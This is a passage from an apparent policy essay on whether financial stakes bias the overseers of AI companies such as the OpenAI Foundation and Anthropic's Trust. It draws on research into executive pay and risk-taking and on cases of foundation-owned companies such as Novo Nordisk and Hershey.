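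The formula overstates this problem because it leaves out the benefits to the AI system's users. In the 2% case, outsiders expect $100 billion of harm. If the system also saved its users $120 billion, an overseer with no stake would now approve the release. If it saved them $80 billion, the overseer would refuse, even though the company's $39 billion gain makes the release worthwhile overall. The overseer therefore makes this mistake only when the release is worthwhile because of the company's profit.

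A legal duty can reduce it further. The purpose of Anthropic's Trust already requires the trustees to give the company's profits some weight, though they receive none. An overseer can take a company's finances seriously without sharing in them, as judges do when they hear business disputes.

The best argument for giving overseers a stake may be that they would fear ruin. In the formula, a 2% chance of losing $130 billion counts as an ordinary cost of $2.6 billion, but an owner with everything in one company may give it more weight. Few people would bet all their savings on a 98% chance of making 10% and a 2% chance of losing it all. Naked Capitalism's *The Moral Hazard of Limited Liability* suggests that this dislike of losses makes shareholders somewhat more cautious, though the effect is weaker if they spread their money across many companies. Armour and Gordon likewise expect a sole owner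 to take fewer risks than diversified shareholders would want.

Because the Foundation lacks other investments, it has little financial reason to worry about harm to the rest of the economy, but a strong one to worry about OpenAI collapsing. An overseer with no shares would lose its position and perhaps its reputation in a collapse, but no money.

A shareholder's fear that the company will fail protects the public only from dangers that would make it fail. Suppose an AI system helps criminals steal $50 billion over two years, and the victims can never prove which system the criminals used. The company's share price might hardly move, in which case its largest shareholder would have little financial reason to delay or halt the system.

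### When the money would go to charity

The Foundation's directors would not personally receive any of the $10 billion that a 26% owner expects from the release. They might still count it as $10 billion more for medical research or AI safety, in line with OpenAI's defence of the stake.

The argument doesn't justify the release in the example. If the directors think a dollar of grants does as much good as a dollar of avoided harm, they should weigh $10 billion of grants against $100 billion of harm and refuse the release. A charity that applied this standard consistently would be more cautious than an ordinary investor with the same shares. It would turn down some worthwhile releases, because it would count only 26% of the company's gain.

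The directors would have to believe that each dollar of their grants does about $10 of good to approve the release. That is possible, since a cheap medicine can be worth far more to a patient than it costs. The reasoning is sound if the directors have evidence for that figure and expect to spend the money while it can still do that much good. It also works better for harm that grants might make up for, such as a wave of fraud, than for a permanent loss of control over AI, which they could not reverse.

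The Foundation's spending so far gives little reason to think it needs more money. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, reported that the Foundation had approved another $1 billion in the past eight months and paid out several hundred million. At that rate, it would take about 110 years to commit the $167 billion it held at the end of 2025. The Foundation is new, much of its wealth is hard to sell, and its grants are growing quickly, so the rate should rise. But for now, an extra $10 billion in share value probably wouldn't let the Foundation make any grant it couldn't already make.

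One way to tell whether the argument has become an excuse is to imagine that the money comes from somewhere else. If a stranger offered the Foundation $10 billion on condition that it accept a 2% chance of a $5 trillion disaster, the directors would surely refuse. If they would approve the same risk when the $10 billion came from a rise in OpenAI's shares, they are not basing their decision on the good the money could do.

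The argument also becomes an excuse if the directors use it for every release. Any profitable release, even a dangerous one, adds to the Foundation's wealth, so the prospect of future grants can't help them tell which releases are safe. The argument is hard to reconcile with the rule in OpenAI Group's charter against weighing shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. The Foundation is a shareholder, so a director who counts its future grants as part of the mission is still weighing a shareholder's financial interests.

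## What studies show about share ownership and corporate risk-taking

In theory, a financial stake makes an overseer more likely to approve releases that are profitable but dangerous. Researchers in finance and accounting have tested similar ideas for decades, mostly by comparing how companies pay their chief executives and directors with how much risk the companies take. They have fairly good evidence that stock options encourage risk-taking, but the evidence on plain shares is mixed.

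These studies usually measure risk by volatility, the size of the swings in a company's share price. Volatility is a poor measure of danger to the public. A drug company that bets everything on one harmless medicine that may not work has a volatile share price, while a chemical company can pollute a river for years as its share price stays steady. Only a few studies come closer to measuring harm, and those matter most for AI safety.

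Researchers often describe a person's holding with two numbers, delta and vega. Delta is how much money the person gains when the share price rises by 1%, and vega is how much they gain when the price becomes slightly more volatile. Someone with $1 million of shares has a delta of $10,000 and a vega of about zero. Options also have a vega, because the holder profits from a large rise but loses no more from a large fall than from a small one.

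### Audit committees paid in stock

US rules let members of a company's audit committee own its shares but bar its auditor from owning any. *Are Independent Audit-Committee Members Objective?* (Magilke, Mayhew and Pike, 2009) cites this difference as one reason to test how stock-like pay affects committee members. In the experiment, participants acted as committee members in a simplified market, and the researchers observed whether they preferred biased financial reports. One version had no stock-like pay. In the second, members could earn a bonus tied to the wealth of current shareholders, and in the third, the bonus was tied to the wealth of future shareholders.

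Members without stock-like pay were the most objective. Those whose bonus depended on current shareholders biased their reports in favour of current shareholders at the expense of future ones, while those whose bonus depended on future shareholders did the reverse.

Critics of stock-based pay often recommend tying it to a company's long-term value. In this experiment, a longer time horizon changed who benefited from the bias but did not remove it. Members favoured whichever group their bonus depended on. Most of the people a dangerous AI model could hurt belong to neither group.

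The researchers set the pay, so the result cannot be due to biased people seeking out stock-based jobs. But the participants did not risk a lawsuit or a ruined career, either of which might make a real committee member more careful. The task also concerned honest reporting, so nobody had to judge whether a product was dangerous.

Studies of real companies have found similar results. *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements* (Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson, 2008) compared 153 companies that had corrected their published accounts because of error or fraud with 153 similar companies that had not. Both short-term and long-term options for audit committee members were associated with more corrections, contrary to the paper's hypothesis that long-term options would be associated with fewer. *Does Equity Compensation Compromise Audit Committee Independence?* (Lynch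 and Williams, 2012) also found more earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make profits look better or smoother, where committee members received options.

These two studies can't show that the options caused the bad accounting, because a company with aggressive managers might both stretch its accounts and pay everyone in options. The experiment avoids that problem but is artificial, while the company data come from real businesses, so their agreement is more convincing than either would be alone.

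### Outside directors and the appetite for risk

*A Dual Agency View of Board Compensation* (Deutsch, Keil and Laamanen, 2011) used data from 1997 to 2006 on the S&P 1500, an index of listed US companies. It found that companies took more risk when they gave stock options to the chief executive, the outside directors or both.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Increase a Company's Risk Taking* reports on an earlier version of this research, covering 1996 to 2002. Outside directors' options had a substantially stronger effect on risk than chief executives' options, even though the directors held only about $100,000 in options on average and the chief executives more than $3.5 million. One possible reason is that outside directors usually earn their living elsewhere, so they have less to fear from a gamble that fails than a chief executive, who may lose a job as well as the value of the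 options.

If that explanation is right, a modest option grant could influence a part-time overseer of an AI company more than its size suggests. However, the effect depended on the chief executive's pay. Giving directors options was associated with more risk-taking when the chief executive had few options, but this link weakened and eventually reversed as the chief executive's options increased. One of the researchers' explanations is that directors and managers who both want to be bold but favour different plans may compromise by changing very little.

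The data cannot fully separate cause from effect. A board planning a risky expansion might offer options to attract directors who are comfortable with risk, in which case the plan would have led to both the options and the risk-taking. The earlier data also mostly predate the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which led many companies to change how their boards worked.

Boumosleh (2012), in *Firm investment decisions, dividend policy*, studied the same question through dividends and also concluded that outside directors' options make companies more willing to take risks. The results also suggested that options align directors' attitudes to risk with those of managers. Shareholders may welcome that, especially if managers are too timid, but it is a drawback in an overseer whose job is to restrain managers. Boumosleh found no sign that directors with options were exploiting shareholders, so the extra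 risk may have been what shareholders wanted.

Companies whose directors voluntarily hold more stock tend to perform better for shareholders afterwards, but required shareholdings show no such link. This may be because directors choose to hold extra shares when they already expect the company to do well. Or companies may already require about the right amount, so small differences don't affect performance.

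Bhagat and Bolton (2019) argue that an insider's share purchases and sales may reveal as much about a company's future as the number of shares the insider owns. A director's holding therefore partly reflects how the director expects the company to perform, which makes it hard to tell how much the holding itself improves the director's work.

### Why companies that grant more equity are different

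The same difficulty affects research on chief executives. In *Managerial incentives and risk-taking*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen found that chief executives with a higher vega spent more on research and development (R&D), spent less on buildings and equipment, and borrowed more. They also found the reverse effect, that companies with riskier policies tended to give their chief executives a higher vega and a lower delta. A biotechnology company might be risky because its chief executive has options, or it might offer options because it needs someone willing to back uncertain research.

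Companies also differ in whom they hire. In *Managerial Attributes, Incentives, and Performance*, Coles found that lasting differences between individual managers accounted for 73% of the explained variation in delta and 60% in vega, two measures of executives' incentives. The results suggest that the lasting part of delta reflects a manager's ability, and the lasting part of vega reflects a manager's willingness to take risks. If so, a company with many option-holders may take more risks mainly because it hired bolder people.

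An ideal test would change executives' stock options and nothing else about the company. A new US accounting rule came close in December 2005. Until then, companies could usually grant options without deducting any cost from their profits, if the purchase price equalled the current share price. The new rule made them deduct the options' fair value, which removed an accounting advantage without changing how options affect a manager's behaviour.

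Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, found that the share of chief executives' pay that came from options then fell by about 17 percentage points. The companies that faced the largest new accounting charges cut options the most. Chief executives' vega fell significantly, but their delta changed much less because companies gave them other performance-based pay. If options had been making companies take risks, those risks should have declined, but Hayes and colleagues found little evidence that they did.

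This seriously challenges the usual view of options, but the test was weaker than it looks. Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, point out that companies had known about the rule for years and more than 100 had started recording the cost voluntarily as early as 2002. The rule also affected all companies at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, add that many companies replaced options with shares that executives receive only if they meet a performance target. Those shares pay nothing below the target and increasing amounts above it, much as an option does.

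The same rule change allows a better comparison in the oil and gas industry. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* compared companies that had paid their chief executives in options with similar companies that hadn't, or that had already recorded the cost of options voluntarily. After the change, the first group greatly increased its hedging, which is the use of contracts to protect against price movements. This suggests that the options had been discouraging chief executives from hedging.

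Shue and Townsend used another method to separate the effect of options from other influences on risk. Many boards fix the value of a chief executive's yearly options for a couple of years and then change it, usually to a higher amount. For example, a chief executive might receive $1 million of options in each of two years and $1.3 million in the third. These changes happen in different years at different companies, and an earlier schedule largely determines their timing. If companies tend to become riskier when a change is due, the options are probably the cause.

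They also compared these plans with ones that fix the *number* of options. Under such plans, a grant becomes more valuable when share prices in the industry rise, which is largely outside the chief executive's control. The two methods gave similar results. At the average grant levels in their data, 10% more new options led to 2.8% to 4.2% more volatility. At a company with 40% volatility, that is a rise to between 41.1% and 41.7%.

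Options did increase risk-taking, but the effect was small and came mostly from more borrowing. More debt magnifies shareholders' gains and losses even if the company's products stay the same. Effects on investment were modest and mostly too weak to distinguish from chance. The study is therefore good evidence that options make chief executives bolder with a company's finances, but much weaker evidence about whether options also lead them to release more dangerous products. Shue and Townsend found signs of a larger effect in high-tech and financial companies, where executives may have more ways to take risks.

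### When a workplace chemical turned out to cause cancer

Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn studied chief executives who learned that their company might already have harmed people. The US government's National Toxicology Program regularly updates an official list of substances that cause cancer. When it adds a chemical, companies whose workers have handled it suddenly face a risk of lawsuits and stricter regulation. The companies can't undo the past exposure, and the researchers found no sign that they had anticipated the listings.

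The researchers compared 143 affected companies with 341 unaffected ones, using new listings between 1985 and 2004. Gormley and Matsa had earlier estimated a typical potential liability at about 5% of a company's assets, enough to raise the median company's chance of financial distress 30-fold. In the new sample, the variance of affected companies' share prices, a measure of volatility, rose by about 60% after a listing.

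Most chief executives have reason to protect their own wealth after such news by borrowing less, building up cash or buying unrelated businesses whose profits could help the company survive. Those with a high vega did less of this. When a chief executive's vega was one standard deviation above average, the company's increase in share-price variance after a listing was 50% larger, and the company was 2.5 percentage points less likely each year to buy a business in another industry.

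Chief executives with a high delta, by contrast, cut debt more and built up more cash. Plain shares seem to have made them more cautious, because a collapse would have cost them a lot of money, while options, with their different payoff, weakened that caution.

This supports the idea that an owner with everything in one company has reason to fear its ruin. However, the caution Gormley and colleagues measured protected the company. They did not measure whether chief executives replaced the chemical, improved ventilation or paid for medical checks. Extra cash might help a company compensate sick workers, but buying an unrelated business does not prevent further cases of cancer. An AI company might similarly build a large reserve for lawsuits without changing its release schedule.

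In the study, boards responded to a listing by giving chief executives less new equity, which made their new pay less sensitive to the share price. Chief executives also exercised about $2 million more in options that year than their counterparts at similar companies. Because the increase in risk came before the cut in equity pay, a comparison that covered only the years after a listing could wrongly suggest that low equity pay makes companies riskier.

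Gormley and colleagues avoided this problem by using each chief executive's holdings from before the listing. But because they knew which industries used a chemical and not which companies did, they probably underestimated the effects. They also could not rule out that bold people had chosen jobs with more stock options, although the findings persisted when they adjusted for differences in age, time in the job and the company's financial health.

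### Options and product recalls

The most relevant evidence on harm to the public comes from food and medical companies. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame studied 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2004 and 2011. Gilroy (2015) reported in *Throwing caution to the wind* that they measured how much of each chief executive's pay came from options over two years, then checked whether the company recalled a product the following year.

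Companies where stock options made up more of executives' pay were more likely to have a recall. Raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability by 35%, according to a press report quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). This is probably a relative increase, which would raise a 10% chance of a recall to 13.5%. Mendoza College of Business' *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* reports that the number of recalls rose too.

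The Notre Dame researchers reasoned that options make a chief executive favour aggressive moves over thorough ones, which leads to mistakes in design, production and distribution. People at an AI company would recognise this mechanism. Suppose a company could launch a new infant formula in spring or spend four more months checking its factory. A successful early launch might raise the share price and make the chief executive's options far more valuable. If the formula were contaminated, the options would be worth nothing, but the chief executive would owe nothing on them.

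Still, recalls are an imperfect measure of harm because they include only defects that somebody found and acted on. A company that recalls a product after the first complaint may be safer than one that ignores 50 complaints and never recalls anything. If chief executives with many options were also more reluctant to admit problems, the study would underestimate the harm. If they ran companies with more new products, and new products have more defects, the study might overstate the effect of the options.

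The researchers tracked the same companies over several years, and all the companies had the same regulator, which makes the comparison fairer. But nobody assigned the options at random, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than Shue and Townsend's timing method, although it measures something much closer to public safety.

The link between options and recalls weakened as chief executives spent longer in the job, and founders were "more or less immune" to the effect. Adam Wowak suggested that founders may care more about protecting the company they built than about becoming richer. This finding doesn't show that founders are careful overall, since they can take large risks for reasons unrelated to options.

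The Notre Dame team did not test restricted stock, which an executive receives only after meeting certain conditions, such as staying for several years. Wowak said it is arguably more balanced than options because its holder loses money when a gamble fails. This argument is reasonable for a contaminated product that could bankrupt its maker, but weaker when most of the damage falls on other people and does not lower the share price.

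Some evidence favours plain shares. Companies whose chief executives and directors own more stock tend to score higher on ratings of corporate social responsibility. But those ratings can reflect good policies as well as good results, and a well-run company may simply be able to afford both generous share plans and a safety department. On this evidence, I would not expect giving directors more shares to make a company safer.

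### Bank chiefs who lost their own money

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 harmed millions of people who owned no bank shares, and many people blamed the way banks paid their executives. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tested this explanation by examining whether chief executives' holdings at the end of 2006 predicted how 95 US banks and other financial companies fared in the crisis.

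These chief executives had a lot to lose. The median one held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times his or her total pay for 2006. If equity makes people careful, the banks whose chief executives had the largest financial incentives should have done best.

Banks did worse in the crisis when their chief executives stood to gain more from a rising share price. Where that gain, in dollars, was one standard deviation larger, the bank's share return was 9.6 percentage points lower during the crisis, and its return on equity, a measure of profit, was 10.5 percentage points lower in 2008.

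Options did not explain the difference. Banks whose chief executives had a greater incentive to increase volatility did no worse than others. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses also did no worse. The chief executives did not sell their shares before or during the crash, so they suffered very large losses. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the most plausible explanation is that these executives took risks they wrongly believed would benefit shareholders.

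This is a problem for the argument that overseers should own shares so that they will look for hidden dangers. The bank chiefs had better information than almost any outside director and a fortune at stake, yet they did not foresee the collapse, or at least did not act as if they had. A large shareholding rewards a person for being right about a risk, but it doesn't give them the judgment needed to be right.

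The study covers one crisis and measures losses to shareholders, not to taxpayers or people who lost their jobs. Banks that took the same gambles might also have attracted executives who liked owning shares. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) contrast the findings with a rival explanation, that pay programmes led executives to take excessive risks for their own benefit at the expense of long-term shareholders. Executives' shareholdings at the end of 2006 can't settle that dispute because they leave out bonuses already received and shares already sold.

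Debt may help explain why plain shares did not make bankers more careful. In a heavily indebted company, an ordinary share behaves a little like an option. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and owes $95 to depositors and lenders, so the shareholders' part is worth $5. If the assets rise by $10, shareholders gain $10, but if the assets fall by $10, shareholders lose only $5 and somebody else bears the rest.

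Chesney, Stromberg and Wagner (2017), in *Managerial incentives to take asset risk*, built measures of executives' incentives that take debt into account. They found that shares could give executives substantial incentives to take risks, an effect that the usual measures, delta and vega, ignore. They also found that only their own measures explained how much risk US financial institutions took with their assets.

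If an AI company causes more damage than it can pay for, the public bears the remaining loss, much as a bank's lenders do when the bank fails. Unlike the public, lenders agree to the risk and charge interest for it. Studies of banks may therefore be a better guide to how share ownership affects risk-taking at such an AI company than studies of ordinary manufacturers, whose worst accidents cost little compared with what they own.

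### From personal pay to a charity's holding

Nearly all this research concerns people whose own wealth rises and falls with the company's value, which isn't true of the OpenAI Foundation's directors. The findings on executives' pay therefore can't show that the Foundation's 26% holding makes its directors reckless.

These studies can't show that the Foundation's stake in OpenAI makes its directors careful either. The chief executives who reacted most cautiously to the carcinogen listings stood to lose a large part of their own wealth. If OpenAI collapsed, the Foundation's directors would keep their houses and savings and would mainly lose their reputations, as an overseer without shares would.

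The Foundation's directors may still want a larger endowment, to fund its grants or for the prestige of leading a richer charity. Magilke and colleagues' experiment suggests that people favour the group whose wealth determines their bonus, but this preference might be weaker in a director who gets no bonus. Companies controlled by charitable foundations are a closer comparison than anything in the research on executive pay.

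Another problem is that the Foundation's 26% holding was 65 times as large as that of the median bank chief in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's data, who owned 0.4% of the bank's shares. Multiplying the effects by 65 wouldn't be sensible, because an owner with that much of a company, and the right to appoint its whole board, can investigate problems or replace managers in ways that a small shareholder can't. Such an owner also has far more money at stake in each decision.

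The evidence on options is the most relevant to the Foundation's warrant. Some options encourage risk more than others. Someone with the right to buy shares at $20 when they trade at $100 loses almost as much from a fall in the share price as an ordinary shareholder does, a point Fahlenbrach and Stulz make in general terms. The Foundation's warrant is at the other extreme because its tenfold target is so far above the starting share price.

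The warrant should therefore affect risk-taking in the same direction as the options in these studies, provided that the Foundation's directors pay attention to it. The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Shue and Townsend mostly studied options with a purchase price equal to the current share price, held by executives who could eventually spend the proceeds. They also found that the extra risk came mainly from debt, whereas the Foundation's main safety decisions are about AI models.

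The research applies more directly to Anthropic's co-founders, and to any other directors who own its stock, because their holdings are personal, as in most of the studies. The recall study's finding about founders is mildly reassuring, but it concerned options, and Anthropic's founders mainly own shares. The banking evidence is less reassuring, because large personal holdings did not prevent disastrous bets at banks.

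Anthropic's trustees most resemble the participants in Magilke and colleagues' experiment who received no stock-like pay. Those participants were the most objective, which the researchers could observe directly because they had designed the market. Trustees choosing directors, and directors deciding whether to release a model, have no correct answer to check against, so they could misjudge the danger even without a financial bias.

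## What happens when charitable foundations own companies

The OpenAI Foundation's directors control shares worth more than $100 billion but may not use them for personal gain. Some Danish foundations have had directors in a similar position for more than a century. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Carlsberg brewery since 1882, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy.

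An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in an ordinary business. Hansmann and Thomsen reported in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2018) that these foundations controlled a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. Typically, a founder nearing the end of a career irrevocably gives their shares to the foundation so that the company can continue without depending on heirs or outside investors.

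When a Danish foundation owns a company, its charter usually puts the company first and charity second. The Hempel Foundation, for example, must secure the future of the Hempel companies on a sound business basis, and can then spend profits on culture, science and other causes. For the OpenAI Foundation, the company is a means to a wider mission. Danish directors can therefore usually fulfill their charter by keeping the company healthy, while OpenAI Foundation directors might have to damage the company to fulfill theirs.

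### Who disciplines an owner that has no owners

Almost nobody can remove the directors of a Danish industrial foundation. They generally choose their own successors, though the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the Carlsberg Foundation's entire board. A state regulator checks that foundations obey the law and their charters, but it can't overrule business decisions and can replace directors only for gross violations. Private citizens generally can't sue over mismanagement.

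The directors also have little to gain financially. In Hansmann and Thomsen's data, they earned about $13,000 a year on average, and a tenth of them earned nothing. They received no stock options or bonuses tied to profits.

Standard economic theory predicts that companies owned by foundations will be badly run, but in Denmark they are on average about as profitable as other companies. That comparison may overstate their performance, because foreign buyers often take over the most profitable ordinary companies, which then drop out of the Danish figures. Smaller foundation-owned companies also tend to do worse than their peers. Schröder and Thomsen looked beyond Denmark in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2025) and found that listed foundation-owned companies performed at least as well as similar companies with other owners.

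Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that directors work hard because they come to see themselves as the founder's heirs. Career ambition is a less likely explanation, since the average director is 64. Whatever the reason, the Danish record weakens the argument that overseers need shares to take their job seriously. It suggests that trustees like Anthropic's can supervise a large company competently, at least when the aim is to keep it profitable.

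### Less debt and longer lives

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with tens of thousands of others between 2003 and 2012. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less. Shareholders' money paid for 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% at the other companies, and the gap remained after adjustments for size, industry and profitability. When a company has less debt, its owners bear more of any loss themselves, which gives them a reason to be cautious.

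Foundation-owned companies also lasted longer. About 30% survived beyond the age of 40, compared with 10% of other companies. This comparison favors foundation-owned companies because founders usually donate a business that has already succeeded for decades, but the gap persisted among older companies. Among companies that had survived for 30 years, 30% of the foundation-owned ones had disappeared by the age of 60, compared with 80% of the others. Companies that disappeared include those that were taken over as well as those that went bankrupt, so part of the difference may be because foundations refuse to sell.

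The evidence of long-term behaviour was weaker. On an index from 0 to 1 that combined investment, employment and financing, foundation-owned companies scored 0.48 and others 0.46. Most of the difference came from financing, and among larger companies the foundation-owned ones scored lower on investment. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that founders with a long-term outlook may be more likely to choose foundation ownership. In a 2019 corrigendum, they disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the research project.

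Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits businesses that can pay for much of their growth themselves. Unlike these companies, OpenAI depends on raising money from investors, who may be less patient than the Foundation.

### How far apart the two boards should be

Hansmann and Thomsen also asked why some foundation-owned companies do better than others. They studied 110 Danish companies and their foundations between 2003 and 2008, and gave each pair a point for every feature that helped separate the foundation from the company. The table applies their test to OpenAI.

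| Feature | Earns a point if | OpenAI Foundation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate boards | No more than two people sit on both | No, nine do |
| Private co-owners | Others own some of the company, but its shares don't trade publicly | Yes |
| Listed shares | The company's shares trade publicly | No |
| Several companies | The foundation owns more than one | No |
| Separate offices | The foundation has its own address | Unclear |
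| General charity | The charter has a general charitable purpose | Arguable |

The highest possible score is five, because a company's shares can't be both private and listed. OpenAI would score between one and three, close to the Danish average of 2.1. A stock market listing wouldn't change OpenAI's total, since it would lose one point and gain another.

Each additional point in a foundation's score was associated with a return on assets 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference when the average return was 5%. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, compared with 3.8% for the rest. Companies owned by higher-scoring foundations also changed chief executives more often, especially when profits were poor.

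Companies did best when some, but no more than a quarter, of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. This makes sense because one or two shared directors can keep the foundation informed without leaving a majority of its board to judge their own work. At OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors (82%) sit on both boards. That isn't unusual by Danish standards, since 39% of the companies had completely overlapping boards, but it puts OpenAI in the group with weaker results. To bring the overlap down to a quarter or less, the two boards could share at most two directors.

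Anthropic's trustees don't sit on the company's board. Danish companies that shared no directors with the foundations that owned them also earned less than average, which suggests that an overseer can be too removed from a company to know what is happening there. But only 7% of the sample, about eight companies, had this arrangement.

Board separation may not have caused all of the difference in profits. Few companies changed their structure during the study, so the results mostly come from comparing different businesses. When Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company with itself over time, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The timing gives some support to a causal effect, because a company's separation score in 1998 predicted its profits in 2003 to 2008, while high profits in 1998 did not lead to a high score later.

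The bigger problem for AI safety is that the index measures how strongly a foundation's directors are encouraged to focus on the company's performance, "especially its profitability". Distance may help directors see a company clearly, but how they act on what they see depends on their goals. A more detached OpenAI Foundation might be quicker to notice that managers had hidden a bad safety test result, but also quicker to replace a chief executive whose caution was losing customers.

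### The industries missing from the studies

The most relevant Danish evidence on danger to the public comes from banks, which Hansmann and Thomsen left out of their main analysis. A 1988 law allowed savings associations to become companies controlled by foundations. The rules required more than half of a foundation's board members to also sit on the bank's board. OpenAI would easily meet that requirement.

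Only six of the 17 savings associations that converted survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and part of the blame fell on foundation directors who had monitored them poorly. The Danish legislature dropped the overlap requirement in 2011. Ordinary banks failed in the crisis too, so we can't conclude that the shared boards were responsible. Still, the failures show that nonprofit ownership doesn't by itself prevent reckless behaviour.

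Thomsen and colleagues also excluded financial companies, and Schröder and Thomsen excluded financial companies and utilities. They had good reasons, such as regulation's effect on profits, but in these industries one company's failure can hurt many outsiders. The owner of a brewery or a hearing-aid maker rarely has to choose between making profits and preventing a public disaster.

Foundation-owned companies seem to behave somewhat better on broader measures. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that, across 28 countries, their environmental, social and governance scores were about eight percentage points higher than those of conventional companies. These scores don't show whether a foundation has ever held back a profitable product because it might be dangerous.

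### The Hershey Trust tries to sell

The Milton Hershey School Trust, which supports a boarding school for needy children in Hershey, Pennsylvania, is the clearest American example of a charity in conflict with the public over a company. In 2002 it held 31% of the common stock of the chocolate maker Hershey Foods and 77% of the votes, according to the Associated Press article *Hershey Trust Decides to Kiss Off All Bids*.

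On July 25 the trust announced that it had ordered the company's executives to seek bids for its stake. The trust wanted to spread its money across other investments. Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news (Klick and Sitkoff 2008, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*).

The town was furious. Residents feared for jobs and tax revenue, neighbours put up signs, and the school's alumni association opposed any deal. The head of the trust hired guards for his home, according to PRovoke Media.

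Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, took the town's side. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Battle Between Hershey Trust and Pennsylvania Turns Bitter* (2002) reported that he asked the Orphans' Court, which oversees charitable trusts in the state, to stop any sale. Fisher argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. The court granted a temporary injunction, and in mid-September the 17 trustees rejected every bid, including a joint offer from Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes. Pennsylvania later changed its law to make trustees consider the local community before selling a controlling stake like this one.

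The trustees had been trying to increase the value and safety of the school's money, which also served their mission. The school needed income, and it didn't need to control a chocolate company to get it. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls the state's handling of the case outrageous and points out that Hershey considered selling more than once.

Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The trust, and so the schoolchildren it supports, bore roughly $850 million of that loss. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that this was a single event at a single company, and that Hershey's shares comfortably beat the market over the surrounding four years. The fall in the share price when the sale collapsed may also reflect what rival chocolate makers would pay for Hershey more than how well the trust was running it.

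The case shows that an attorney general can stop a charity that holds 77% of a company's votes. However, Fisher had almost eight weeks after the announcement before the trustees backed down, and the people at risk lived in the state where he was running for governor. The attorneys general of California and Delaware might have far less time to stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model, and most of the people it endangered would live outside those states.

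### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation resembles the OpenAI Foundation more closely. It owns more than 25% of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk and has more than 70% of the votes (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). It gives money to health and science, and a higher share price helps it give more.

In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs. Its shares slumped, and it replaced its chief executive. The foundation then demanded a new board, but the company's directors offered only to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity. On October 21 Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides could not agree and that seven directors would leave, including the chair, Helge Lund, and all the independent members.

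Shareholders met on November 14, and the foundation's votes decided the outcome. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, also became chair of the company. Only two of the five directors elected by shareholders were then independent, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, though the company planned to have at least four by March 2026.

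The foundation's stated reasons were commercial. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that Sørensen wanted to help the new managers restore the company's growth, and that he said the old board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market, which he called "our daily bread". The foundation also said a quick change was in the interest of the company and its shareholders. It did not accuse the departing directors of endangering patients or neglecting its charitable mission.

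The foundation may not have had to choose between its mission and the value of its shares, because selling more of an effective drug treats more patients and the profits pay for research. The episode is therefore a poor test of what a foundation would do if the two conflicted. But it shows that a charity with about a quarter of a company's shares can be an impatient owner, since the foundation took 24 days to replace most of a board that it considered too slow.

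The OpenAI Foundation could use its power in the same way. If OpenAI's directors held a model back for a year while a competitor took OpenAI's customers, the Foundation could replace them with people who would release it sooner, perhaps sincerely believing that a stronger OpenAI served the mission. The charter's rule against weighing profits in safety decisions should discourage this, but the Foundation could say it was replacing the directors for slow management.

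Some Danish investors objected to how close the two organisations were. Mikael Bak, head of the Danish Shareholders' Association, told Reuters reporters Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that foundation ownership needs an arm's-length approach and called for an independent chair. Sørensen was still the company's chair at its annual meeting in March 2026.

### Why American foundations rarely own companies

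Industrial foundations were also once common in the United States. In 1965 the US Treasury complained that running a business distracted foundation managers from charity, gave them opportunities for self-dealing and put taxpaying competitors at a disadvantage. It also objected that donors could take a tax deduction for donating shares, keep control of the company through a foundation and leave charities waiting years for any money.

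Congress responded in 1969 by limiting how much of a company a private foundation can own. A foundation, together with its major donors, its managers and their families, can now generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated people effectively control the company. A foundation that receives a larger holding as a gift usually has five years to reduce it. One that keeps too much pays a tax of 10% of the excess, and then 200% if it still doesn't sell.

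Since 2018, Congress has also allowed a private foundation to own all of a company's voting stock, but only if the company's profits go to charity and it operates independently. One condition is that most of the foundation's directors are not directors or officers of the company, a kind of separation that OpenAI lacks.

None of these limits applies to most public charities, such as hospitals, schools and organisations that raise money from many donors. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation has filed its tax returns as a public charity. If it were a private foundation, its 26% stake would exceed the 20% limit, and it couldn't use the 35% exception because it controls the company.

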